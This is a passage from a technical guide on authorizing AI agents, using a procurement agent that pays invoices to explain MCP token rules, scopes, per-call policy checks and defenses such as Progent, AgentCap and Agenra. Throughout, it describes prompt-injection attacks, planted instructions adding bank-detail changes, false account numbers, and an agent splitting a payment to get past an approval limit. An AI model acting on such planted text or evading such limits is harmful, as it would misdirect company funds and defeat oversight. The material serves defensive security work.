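Suppose the accounts payable manager asks the procurement agent to pay Friday's approved invoices. The manager may release payments of up to $20,000 and change vendors' bank details. The agent's own account has a payment limit of $5,000 and no access to bank details. The task covers the invoices in Friday's batch, which include invoice 4471 for $3,200.

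| Request | User's rights | Agent's rights | Task's needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 4471 for the manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay an $8,000 invoice in the batch | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Pay a $3,200 invoice outside the batch | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change a vendor's bank details | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Pay invoice 4471 for a clerk without payment rights | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

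If the agent were limited only by borrowed rights, the first four requests would all succeed. If it were limited only by its own identity, it would pay the invoice for the clerk. Both limits together would still let it pay the invoice outside the batch, so the task has to be a separate limit. That limit would also block the software renewal in OpenAI's example.

The rule also needs to cover runs that no employee starts. If the agent pays invoices at 2 a.m., the company can apply the rights of the manager who approved the batch. Otherwise, only the agent's own rights and the task's needs determine what the agent may do.

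The operator also has to define the task outside the model. If the agent could describe its own task, a planted instruction could add "update the vendor's bank details" to the description, and the check would pass. The rule does not catch a false account number on an invoice in the batch, because paying that invoice is within all three limits. Catching it requires checking the call's arguments.

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

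To apply the user's limit, the company needs a reliable way to tell each server who the employee is and what they may do. In ordinary MCP, each employee authorises each server separately. IETF's *ID Token Authz Grant* (2025), a draft from the internet's main standards body, points out that such a connection between two applications is invisible to the identity provider the employee uses to sign in to both. The company then has no central list of what its employees have connected.

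Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an extension to MCP, gives that decision to the identity provider. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced it as stable on June 18. The extension's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, sets out the flow. For a clerk whose agent needs a finance server that supports the extension, it would run as follows:

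1. The clerk signs in to the MCP client through the identity provider. The client receives an ID token, a signed statement of who the clerk is, and stores it.
2. The client sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks for access to the finance server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the clerk qualifies, it returns another signed statement, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. (A JWT is a common format for signed tokens.) If not, the client gets an error.
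4. The client sends the ID-JAG to the finance server's authorization server, the service that issues its tokens, and receives an access token in exchange.
5. The client calls the finance server with the access token, and repeats this step for every later call.

The clerk signs in once and never meets a consent screen for the finance server. Each party verifies a different part of the arrangement.

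| Party | What it verifies | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | The clerk's sign-in, groups and roles, and any further conditions for access | The tool calls that follow |
| Finance server's authorization server | The ID-JAG's signature, issuer, intended recipient and expiry, and which finance account and permissions match it | Whether the company's policy was sensible |
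| Finance MCP server | On each request, that the access token is valid, was issued for this server and has enough scope | Whether the clerk's groups have changed since the token was issued |

The MCP client isn't in the table because it mainly passes signed statements from one party to the next. It can't alter the ID-JAG to give itself more access, because the signature would no longer match.

The extension works only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all support it. According to WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, the MCP server must also already have single sign-on set up with the customer's identity provider. At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider, and the supported servers came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. None of these is an accounting system, so the procurement agent's operator would have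 to ask the finance vendor to support the extension or add support to a server the operator runs.

Anthropic offers EMA in Claude as a beta. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* explains that administrators can keep ordinary browser sign-in enabled alongside it. If EMA sign-in fails, Claude asks the user to sign in individually. This keeps people working when the identity provider fails, but it also lets them bypass the central policy. Administrators can instead require a connector to use only the identity provider, which is the better setting for finance. Employees can still add personal connectors unless another control prevents it.

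The flow begins with a person signing in, so it suits a clerk who uses an agent during the day better than it suits a scheduled run. The Client Credentials extension fits the overnight payments better, but the operator has to apply the approving manager's limits separately.

### Why a token works at only one server

The access token from the last exchange should work only at the finance server. The MCP specification of July 28, 2026 requires a client to name the intended server in the `resource` field of every token request, so that the server can check that the token is meant for it.

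Suppose the procurement agent also uses an email server that an attacker has compromised. If the agent sent its finance token to that server by mistake, the attacker could try it on other systems. If each server accepts only tokens issued for it, the attacker can't use the finance token elsewhere or an email token at the finance server. But the attacker could still use the finance token at the finance server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens to limit that damage.

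The `resource` field restricts a token only if the authorization server supports it, and clients must send the field even to an authorization server that ignores it. An operator should therefore check what the issued token contains and test whether a second server accepts the token.

The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received from the client to the system behind it. If the finance MCP server forwarded the agent's token and the finance system accepted it, the agent could use the same token there directly and bypass any rate limits or checks in the MCP server. The finance system's log might also attribute the request to the wrong program. If several systems accepted the same token, a break-in at one would give the attacker access to the rest.

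The MCP server has to obtain a separate token for the finance system from that system's own authorization server. This keeps the agent's connection to the MCP server separate from the server's connection to the finance system, but the finance system may then record only that the MCP server called, not which agent made the request. Including the same correlation ID in the logs of both systems makes it possible to trace the call back to the agent.

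The July revision applied the same idea to the client's registration. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that a client's credentials belong to the authorization server that issued them, so the client may not reuse them with another server. Tabata stresses that OAuth deployments had used these methods for years before the revision.

### What MCP leaves optional

A product described as supporting MCP may have none of these protections. The specification separates what implementations must do from what they should or may do.

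| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Authorization as a whole | Optional |
| Following MCP's authorization rules on an HTTP server that uses authorization | Recommended |
| Naming the intended server in token requests | Required of clients |
| Checking that a token was issued for this server | Required of servers |
| Forwarding the client's token to another system | Forbidden |
| Short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
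| Refresh tokens | At the authorization server's discretion |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization and Client Credentials | Optional extensions, off by default |

The required parts apply only once an implementation uses authorization at all.

Servers that run on the employee's own machine usually exchange messages with the client through standard input and output (STDIO), a basic channel between programs on one computer. Model Context Protocol recommends that these servers skip its authorization rules and take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The credential could be an API key, which works as a password for software, stored in a configuration file.

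Such a key might open the whole finance account and never expire. The identity provider may have no token to refuse, and an administrator may have no consent to withdraw. The local server also runs with the same privileges as the MCP client, so a malicious server could read the employee's files as well as the key. Model Context Protocol recommends running local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. For the procurement agent, the operator would do better to run the finance server centrally, where it can require short-lived tokens, and keep local servers for work that needs no company credential, such as converting a PDF.

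### How scopes become too broad

A token for the right server can still allow too much there, partly because of how MCP clients request scopes. When a client first contacts a server without a token, the server should reply with the scopes that the request needs. If the reply leaves them out, the client asks for every scope the server publishes. Model Context Protocol explains that a general-purpose client doesn't know enough to choose, so the authorization server and the user can decide during consent. EMA has no consent screen, so the administrator has to choose beforehand. In Claude's version, an administrator chooses during setup which scopes Claude may request and can narrow them for individual roles.

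Scopes also accumulate. Say the procurement agent starts the day with permission to read invoices. At 10 a.m. it tries to release a payment, and the server refuses and names the missing scope. The client is then supposed to request a token with both the old scopes and the new one, so that it doesn't lose access it needs elsewhere. If the authorization server grants the request, the agent can still release payments at 4 p.m., when it is only answering vendors' questions.

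Two settings can interrupt this. The authorization server may grant fewer scopes than the client requested. A client that acts on its own behalf, as the overnight agent would, may also abort after such a refusal instead of asking for more. Aborting is safer for an unattended agent, but it leaves the batch unfinished in the morning.

Server developers add to the problem when they define scopes such as `full-access`, or bundle unrelated permissions to avoid prompting users again later. The Model Context Protocol's guidance lists both as common mistakes. A broad token gives a thief more access, and it is harder to cancel because cancelling it interrupts everything that depends on it. It also makes logs less informative, because if every call uses `full-access`, the scope doesn't show whether the agent was reading an invoice or paying one.

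Reviewers should consider all of an agent's permissions together, because reviewing each scope alone will miss some risks. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, tickets and a code repository, where each connection looks low-risk but together they allow actions that nobody approved as a whole. The procurement agent's access to vendors' mail and its payment rights are another such combination.

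### How old a decision can be

Under EMA, as in OAuth generally, the policy check happens before the client gets its access token, not at each call. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* describes EMA's main limit as being that it determines whether a user can connect a client to a server and with what scope, but does not inspect what passes between them afterwards. If a clerk leaves the accounts department at 10:05, an hour-long token issued at 10:00 may keep working until 11:00.

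The systems that receive the calls can close part of this gap. Microsoft recommends that each system recheck roles and scope on every call instead of relying on the agent's software to do it. The finance system could look up the clerk's current rights before each payment. At 100 calls a minute, this is a small load for most databases. The check works only if the system's developers built the lookup, and buyers of a finished product often can't add it.

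The other remedy is to shorten the tokens' lifetimes, which an operator can usually do without changing the finance system. The table assumes one token for each of the five sub-agents.

| Token lifetime | Calls before all five tokens expire | New tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 6,000 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 30 |
| 1 minute | 100 | 300 |

Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* argues that EMA makes short token lifetimes practical, because the client can check with the identity provider without interrupting anyone. With ordinary consent, frequent renewal might mean frequent prompts. But a short lifetime achieves little if the finance server's authorization server issues a refresh token, because the client can then renew without a fresh policy check by the identity provider. The operator should test whether renewal goes back to the identity provider.

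Short token lifetimes also make the agent depend more on the identity provider. With one-minute tokens, a five-minute fault at the provider would stop Friday's payments. Ten minutes is a reasonable starting point for read-only sub-agents. A shorter lifetime makes sense for the payment sub-agent, since a late payment usually costs less than a wrong one.

### Permissions for one task

Short-lived tokens limit how long an agent keeps a permission it should not have, but a hijacked agent needs only one call to make a bad payment. Task-specific permissions address this by keeping the right to make payments out of every token until a payment has been approved.

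Microsoft suggests keeping the agent's identity stable and putting the time limit on its rights. The payment sub-agent would normally only be able to read the batch. When the manager approves Friday's batch, the identity provider adds the right to release those payments, and removes it when the batch closes. The right also needs a fixed expiry, such as noon, in case the batch never closes. Microsoft observes that temporary access without an expiry becomes permanent in practice.

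Microsoft is building this into Entra, its identity provider, as Dynamic Permissions. It announced the feature on October 19, 2026, as part of a set of agent controls described in Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026), an agent gets only the authority an approved task needs, only for as long as the task needs it, and never more than its user has. This is close to the rule of three limits above. Employees keep their existing access. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* gives the example of an agent that analyses accounting documents. The agent would start with no standing permissions and receive only the access it needs for this work.

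The feature was in preview by November 17, when *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) described its catalogue, detections and rules for separation of duties. Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that nobody should hold two rights that together would allow fraud. For the procurement agent, the obvious pair is changing bank details and releasing payments. *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* (Nair, 2026) presents the feature as a way to find agents with too much access as well as to grant permissions by task.

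Task permissions are harder to operate than short credential lifetimes because somebody has to work out what each task needs. Permissions that are too narrow stop the agent halfway through a batch, which tempts administrators to widen them. Christodorescu and colleagues explained why it is difficult to work out those needs for an agent that takes any written instruction. It is easier for the procurement agent, which repeats a few kinds of job. Its operator could define separate roles for reading invoices, questioning a vendor, correcting a record and releasing an approved batch. An agent with unpredictable work gains less from predefined roles, and short lifetimes may be all that its operator can maintain.

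Payments warrant using both methods together. If a task permission relies on a one-hour token, the agent could keep its access for almost an hour after the task ends unless the finance system checks again. The token should therefore expire soon after the work is due to end.

### Testing the credentials

To test these controls, the security reviewer lists every credential the agent can use and confirms that each has an owner, a scope and an expiry. The identity provider's records are a good place to start but won't be complete, so the reviewer also needs to search the harness's configuration, the environment settings of local servers, and the stores where MCP servers keep their own tokens.

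Model providers' keys belong on the list too. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* explains that MCP is phasing out a feature that let servers use a language model through the client. Servers that need a model will call the provider directly, with keys that someone has to store, renew and revoke.

For the procurement agent, the list might look like this, with one credential that fails.

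| Credential | Owner | Scope | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail sub-agent's access token | Accounts payable manager | Read the invoice mailbox | 10 minutes |
| Matching sub-agent's access token | Accounts payable manager | Read invoices and purchase orders | 10 minutes |
| Vendor-query sub-agent's access token | Accounts payable manager | Send email to vendors on record | 10 minutes |
| Correction sub-agent's access token | Accounts payable manager | Edit invoice records, except bank details | 10 minutes |
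| Payment sub-agent's access token | Accounts payable manager | Release payments in one approved batch | 5 minutes; the right itself ends with the batch or at noon |
| Finance MCP server's token for the finance system | Finance-system owner | The functions behind the approved tools | 10 minutes |
| Harness's key for the model provider | Platform administrator | Model requests only | 30 days |
| Local invoice scanner's API key | Unknown | Whole finance account | None |

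The agent builder may have added the scanner's key during a trial and forgotten it. The company should cancel the key and, if anyone still needs the scanner, replace it with a credential that has all three properties. An owner should be a named person who confirms the entry, rather than a team, because a team can be listed without any of its members knowing the credential exists.

The reviewer then has to show that the entries are true. On a test copy of the finance system, an engineer uses each credential without the model in four ways:

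- for a permitted action, which should succeed
- for an action outside its scope, which should fail with status 403 on an MCP server
- at a different server, which should fail with status 401
- after its expiry, which should also fail with status 401

The permitted action comes first because a credential that never worked would pass the other three checks. Systems that don't use MCP may return other codes, but their refusals should be just as definite. After the identity provider has removed the test user from the accounts group, the engineer should also have the client try to renew a token. If the renewal succeeds, the token's short lifetime isn't enforcing current policy.

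A search can miss a credential, so the reviewer compares the list with a week of the finance system's logs. Every action by the agent should match a listed credential and the employee the agent acted for. If the logs show a payment made under a clerk's name while the clerk was on holiday, the agent may still be using an unlisted session borrowed from the clerk.

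## Checking each tool call against policy

Limits on credentials don't catch a false account number on an invoice in Friday's batch. To catch it, a program has to examine each tool call's arguments before the call takes effect. The operator has to decide where this check runs, what rules it applies and what record of earlier calls it uses.

### Where a rule can sit

The easiest place to write a rule is the prompt. The operator could tell the procurement agent never to pay more than $5,000 without approval, and the model would usually comply. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that such an instruction does not enforce the rule, because a model follows instructions only with some probability, nobody can verify its behaviour against every possible attack, and a prompt leaves no record of a decision.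 They still see value in training models to resist bad instructions, because it leaves fewer bad calls for other controls to catch.

A rule in the prompt can also disappear during a long job. When a conversation outgrows the model's input limit, many harnesses replace the older parts with a summary. By the fortieth invoice, the procurement agent might be working from a summary that omits the payment limit. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Extracting the constraints separately and pinning them in the model's input preserved most of them. The paper also cites a study of the instruction files that agents load, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

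The table compares the prompt with three places where software can block a call.

| Place | What it can check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing | Any call the model makes despite the instruction |
| Harness | The tool, the arguments, the user's task and the agent's earlier steps | Calls from other software that holds the same credential |
| Gateway | The tool, the token and, if it opens the message, the arguments | Tools built into the harness, and ordinary-looking calls that aren't part of the task |
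| Company system | The account, the record and what every other program has done to it | Anything the account may do, whatever the reason |

A harness can treat the model's output as a proposal and execute it only if the host application's rules allow it. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built this way but offers no formal guarantee of safety. Developers can't assume a framework does this checking. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which controlled which tools the model could use but did not check argument values by default.

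Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, because a check close to the company system is harder to bypass than one close to the model but has less information about the task. For the procurement agent, the gateway is a good place for the main policy, because one copy covers all five sub-agents. The harness should attach the batch number to each call so that the gateway can match the call to its job. The finance system should keep its own payment ceiling in case a call bypasses the gateway.

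### Allow, ask or deny

The check is a function with four inputs and three possible answers:

`check(agent, tool, arguments, history) → allow, ask or deny`

The policy check uses the agent's identity, which comes from its token, and the tool and arguments, which come from the call. It also uses a history of earlier calls and decisions, which the checking program keeps where the agent can't edit it. The check returns one of three decisions: "allow" sends the call on, "deny" returns an error to the harness, and "ask" holds the call until a person decides. If no rule matches, the decision is "deny". The gateway also blocks the call if the check is unavailable, which engineers call failing closed.

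A first policy for the procurement agent needs only five lines:

```
deny   change_bank_details
ask    release_payment       if amount > 5000
allow  release_payment       if amount <= 5000
allow  get_invoice
deny   everything else
```

If a call matches several rules, the strictest one applies. The policy gives these answers:

| Call | Answer |
|---|---|
| Read invoice 4471 | Allow |
| Pay invoice 4471, for $3,200 | Allow |
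| Pay an $8,000 invoice | Ask |
| Change a vendor's bank details | Deny |
| Email a vendor about a discrepancy | Deny |
| Make one payment of $20,000 | Ask |
| Make five payments of $4,000 to the same vendor | Allow, five times |

The agent's own account can't release more than $5,000, so an approved payment above that amount has to use the approver's rights.

The main reason to make "deny" the default is that missing rules are easier to notice. The policy should have allowed the refused email, because questioning vendors is part of the agent's job, and someone will notice on the first day and add a rule. If the default were "allow", a missing rule about bank details might go unnoticed until a payment went to the wrong account.

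### Why the policy needs a running total

The five payments of $4,000 are a more serious problem. Each is under the limit, but together they move $20,000, which would have needed approval as a single payment. This can happen without anyone intending fraud, because an agent that gets no answer to its request for a $20,000 payment may find that smaller payments go through. At 20 calls a minute, the payment sub-agent could send all five in 15 seconds.

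To prevent this, the rule has to add up what the agent has already paid:

`ask release_payment if amount + paid_in_last_7_days(payee) > 5000`

The matching "allow" rule must use the same sum. The first $4,000 payment goes through and brings the total to $4,000. A second would bring it to $8,000, so the check requires approval. Further attempts also require approval, because the total stays at $4,000 until someone approves another payment. The agent can therefore send $4,000 without approval instead of $20,000.

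The total works only if the operator gets several details right:

- All five sub-agents must share one total, or each could pay $4,000.
- The check must add the amount when it allows the call, not when the bank confirms the payment. Otherwise two simultaneous calls could both pass.
- The total must be stored outside the conversation, because a summary or a restart could erase it.
- The payee should be identified by bank account, because two vendor records can lead to the same account.
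- The check must reject negative amounts, which would lower the total.

A fraudster could still wait a week between payments or spread them over several accounts. A longer window and a limit on the whole batch would help, but both would interrupt more legitimate work. Even the seven-day rule holds up payment to a stationery supplier that sends three $2,000 invoices in a week, because the third brings the total to $6,000.

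### Progent: rules over tools and arguments

Writing a separate policy for every task would take an operator a long time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policy and conventional software to enforce it. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted recipients. Progent applies forbidding rules before allowing rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent a message to try something else by default, but it can instead end the run or refer the call to the user.

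The model drafts the initial policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. The agent may later need tools that nobody could have predicted from the request, so the model can propose changes to the policy. The model decides whether a change might be needed without seeing the latest tool result, and reads that result only when writing a new policy.

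An SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, then compares the two policies. If *A(P)* is the set of calls the current policy allows and *A(P′)* is the set the proposed one allows, the change takes effect automatically only if

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*.

The new policy can therefore remove permissions without approval, but adding even one call requires it. If hidden text in a vendor's email causes the policy-writing model to add `change_bank_details`, the solver detects that the new policy allows more than the old one, and a person can refuse the change. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of changes widened the policy.

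*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises an earlier version of Progent because hostile tool results could lead it to relax its own rules and because handwritten policies are error-prone. The solver prevents the rules from loosening silently, but a hurried employee may still approve a bad change. Progent also doesn't address attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to prefer one legitimate supplier over another, or attacks that only change what the agent writes.

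A developer can build Progent into the harness with a few lines of code, or run it as a proxy without changing the agent. The proxy can't check calls to tools built into the harness.

### AgentCap: signed permission for each call

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, replace standing permissions with a signed token for each request. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine checks seven conditions:

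- The system has not isolated the agent for earlier suspicious behaviour.
- The tool is in the approved catalogue.
- Protected arguments come from an acceptable source.
- The policy permits the purpose the agent has declared.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent has completed any required earlier steps.
- The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination within the session.

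If all seven conditions hold, the engine issues a token for that action and resource. In the example policy for a bank, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds, works once, and requires the agent to have already obtained permission to check the balance. A separate gateway verifies the token before it forwards the call.

AgentCap guards against the false account number by checking where arguments come from. The policy's author marks certain arguments as protected and certain sources as trusted. AgentCap records the values from each source and refuses a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted text. If the procurement agent tries to pay an account number that appears in a vendor's invoice but not in the finance system's vendor record, AgentCap refuses the payment. This protection depends on the author marking the right arguments and sources, and it fails if someone has already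 put a false number in the vendor record.

AgentCap also limits the permissions one agent can pass to another. A sub-agent's token must cover the same action and resource as its parent's. It can't allow more uses or last longer than the parent's, and it must allow fewer further handovers. The delegating agent signs the new token, and the gateway checks every signature back to the policy engine. If the main procurement agent gave the payment sub-agent permission to make one payment, the sub-agent could not turn it into permission to make two. Agents can still send each other messages, but messages don't grant permissions.

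### Agenra: rules that depend on earlier calls

Some actions are safe only after certain others, or only once. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such rules. In its main example, an agent may send the public parts of a private report to Alice, at most once. The text must come from an approved redaction tool, and the address must come from a particular directory lookup. Agenra tracks the origin of each value as well as its content, so it blocks the agent from sending identical text that came from another tool.

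For the procurement agent, an equivalent policy would require the payee's account number to match the one returned by a vendor record lookup. If a later lookup returned a different number, Agenra would reject both numbers for the rest of the task. This would catch a change of bank details during a payment run.

Each call needs a matching permission in both the user's list and the application's list. Agenra returns "allow", "pause" or "deny", and deducts one use from each matching permission before the tool runs. It does not restore the use if the tool fails, because the call may still have had an effect. For example, a payment request that times out may have reached the bank.

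When permissions have use limits, a policy change that looks harmless can block legitimate work and allow actions the original policy prevented. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, one to delete file A and one to delete file B, and an administrator widens the permission for B to cover either file. If the agent then deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. It can, however, delete A again if someone has recreated it.

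Agenra can check whether a revised policy still permits every sequence of calls that the old one did. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 revisions they wrote. Agenra certified all 21 that still permitted every old sequence and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified revision may still be unsafe because it can also permit new calls, such as a second email when the email limit is raised from one to two.

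The core of Agenra is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The proofs cover how the core applies a policy, but not whether the policy is right. They also don't cover the Python code that connects the core to the tools, and they assume that calls arrive one at a time, so calls from five busy sub-agents would have to queue. Agenra's limits count uses rather than money, so a limit of one payment of up to $5,000 per vendor would stop the split payment, but would also prevent paying two legitimate $1,000 invoices from the same vendor.

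### How well the designs worked

Most of the tests use hidden instructions to divert an agent from its task. AgentDojo does this with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. Agent Security Bench (ASB) and InjecAgent use other sets of tools and attacks. The table gives results without each design, then with it.

| Design and test | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Delay |
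|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Maintained | No figure given |
| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same | No figure given |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | Under 0.2 ms per check |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | Same |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | Same |
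| AgentCap, InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | Same |
| Agenra, report delivery | Qwen | 15 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 in both | 1.3–3.0 ms for a job of 3–5 calls, tools included |
| Agenra, report delivery | Hermes | 1 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 in both | Same |

The testers automatically approved every wider policy, so Progent's low attack rates did not depend on people refusing bad requests. The initial policy alone reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. With a human reviewer, the rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness. Progent applies rules without a model call, but it needs at least one after each tool call to decide whether to update the policy, so it probably adds more delay than the other two.

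Suresh and Gao also tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without an attack, it completed 68.0% of tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap and about 81% for an unprotected agent. They found that Progent's generated rules often blocked legitimate calls because the policy-writing model had not anticipated their arguments. Progent also let through more attacks than AgentCap, which implies a rate above AgentCap's 5.1%. That is at least five times the rate Progent's developers measured, though Suresh and Gao included two attack tasks that the developers had excluded.

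The comparison favours AgentCap in one respect, because Suresh and Gao wrote its policies by hand from descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, while Progent had to generate its policies during the run. For InjecAgent, they used a list that matched each task to its legitimate tool. A company could write such a list for an agent that repeats a few kinds of job, as the procurement agent does and a general office assistant does not. The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o either needed no tool call or used arguments or data fields that the policies did not mark.

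The evidence for Agenra's effect on agents is weaker. A simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand stopped the same attacks. They also tested three configurations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials could not show a benefit. The researchers ran all the agent trials before adding the rule on where the email's text must come from. When they replayed the recorded calls, the earlier policy accepted five that the new rule rejects, which shows that even specialists writing a policy for one small task had left out a requirement.

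### What cloud permissions cover

Surapani and colleagues regard cloud providers' simpler permission systems as the closest deployed approximation to a check on every call. On Amazon Web Services, administrators write Identity and Access Management (IAM) policies that control which action groups, or categories of tools, each agent built with Amazon's Bedrock service may use. An administrator could give the payment tools to the payment sub-agent and withhold them from the sub-agent that reads vendors' mail. Since each permission covers a whole group, `change_bank_details` and `release_payment` should be in separate groups.

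IAM has no information about which task justifies a call, which employee asked for it, or what the agent did beforehand. It could keep the mail sub-agent away from payments, but it would allow the split payment. The operator would have to enforce the amount limit and track the running total in its own gateway or in the finance system. Shi and colleagues similarly consider existing policy languages poorly suited to agents whose needs change as they work. The languages they criticize include Cedar, a general language for detailed access rules.

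### When an "allow" outlives its reason

A gateway may save time by storing an authorisation decision and reusing it, but this is dangerous when the facts behind the decision change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe an agent that handles customer support tickets and relies on stored authorisation decisions. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can reach sensitive account functions that should need a new check for each request.

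Suppose the procurement gateway decides to allow payments to a vendor and reuses that decision for an hour, but the finance team suspends the vendor for suspected fraud five minutes later. As with an hour-long token, the old decision stays in force until it expires, and the payment sub-agent could make 1,100 more calls in that time. If the gateway reuses the decision without running the check, it also skips the running total. The sub-agent's five-minute token wouldn't prevent this if the gateway kept applying the old decision after each renewal.

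The safest way to avoid relying on outdated policy decisions is to run a new check for every call. Storing decisions saves little time if a check takes a fraction of a millisecond, as AgentCap's does. If the check depends on a slow lookup, the gateway can store decisions for reading invoices but not for payments. It should discard stored decisions whenever the policy or the vendor's status changes.

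Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that an agent can also repeat an action that a person approved only once. This can happen when the agent retries a step or restarts after a crash, because each attempt receives a new single-use token. The single-use limit then applies to each attempt rather than to the approval. To prevent this, the service that issues the tokens has to count how often the agent has used each approval and keep that count through a restart.

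### Permissions that combine across agents

Rules that are sensible for each agent can fail when several agents work together. Suppose one sub-agent reads mail, a second may edit invoice amounts, and a third may pay invoices up to $5,000. A vendor emails to say that an invoice for $320 should have been for $3,200. The mail sub-agent passes this on, the correction sub-agent changes the record, and the payment sub-agent pays it. Every call complies with the rule for its agent, but the company has paid ten times what it owed based only on the vendor's email.

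A shared history would let the policy return "ask" for any payment if another sub-agent has changed the invoice since a person approved it. AgentCap's forbidden combinations serve a similar purpose, but someone must first identify each dangerous combination.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to search for them before deployment. The security team draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that their combined permissions span a large enough part of the company. To measure the span, the team places all resources in a tree of departments. The distance between two resources is

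*d = F × 2^−(2D+1)*

where *D* is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit containing both, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Resources in distant departments therefore score higher than those in the same one.

The method then looks for dangerous patterns along the arrows. In Parisel's invented finance company, one agent requests access to a restricted release and writes the supporting evidence. Another agent reads that evidence and decides whether to grant access. Neither agent's permissions are excessive by themselves, but the requester can influence the decision on its own request.

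The result depends heavily on how large a span the company chooses to flag. Parisel's example uses a threshold of about 0.22, which catches links between finance and engineering. Two agents that work only within finance can't score more than 2 × 2^−5, or about 0.06. The method would miss the correction and payment sub-agents unless the company lowered the threshold, which would give reviewers more links to examine. Parisel works through this one example and does not test the method on a real company.

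Access to several sources can also reveal information without any improper action. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads someone's calendar, location, email and contacts, and infers relationships that no single source shows. They found no settled method for limiting this.

### Blocked work and missed harm

Tightening a policy prevents more harm but also blocks more legitimate work. In Suresh and Gao's tests without attacks, AgentCap lowered the task completion rate by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. For the procurement agent, that might mean a clerk has to finish 3 to 12 more jobs in every hundred.

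Whether a strict rule is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a wrongly blocked payment takes $10 of a clerk's time to sort out, and a wrong payment loses $4,000. One wrong payment then costs as much as 400 wrongly blocked ones, so payments deserve strict rules. Wrongly blocking an invoice lookup may also cost $10, but an unnecessary lookup by the matching sub-agent usually does no harm, so a rule that allows lookups broadly is reasonable.

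One mistaken refusal can lead to others. AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal. With the default settings, the first refusal lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.56, and the example rule for sending money requires 0.8. Each normal result closes only 1% of the remaining gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal results before it could send money again. This is useful against a hijacked agent, but it would halt legitimate payments if the refusal was a mistake. Operators who use such scores should let a person restore them after reviewing the refusal.

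The policy check should return "ask" for calls that are unusual but plausible, as long as people don't get so many questions that they approve them without reading. Surapani and colleagues suggest using risk estimates to decide which otherwise permitted calls need approval, but never to override a fixed prohibition, so the procurement agent still could not change bank details however low the estimated risk.

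With better records, a monitor can block fewer harmless actions under the same rules. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a monitor caught most chains of harmful actions in old logs but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps. In their own test of 240 simulated runs, a log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the planted faults. Adding records of what entered the model's memory, summaries and approvals raised this to 98.3%, with no false alarms. They designed both the faults and the records, so the difference could be smaller in a real company.

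### A test set for the policy

As with the credentials, an engineer tests the policy without the model, on a test copy of the finance system. The tests below apply once the operator has added the running total, a rule for emailing vendors, and the checks on account numbers and edited invoices. Each test starts with an empty payment history unless the table gives one.

| Type | Call | Expected answer |
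|---|---|---|
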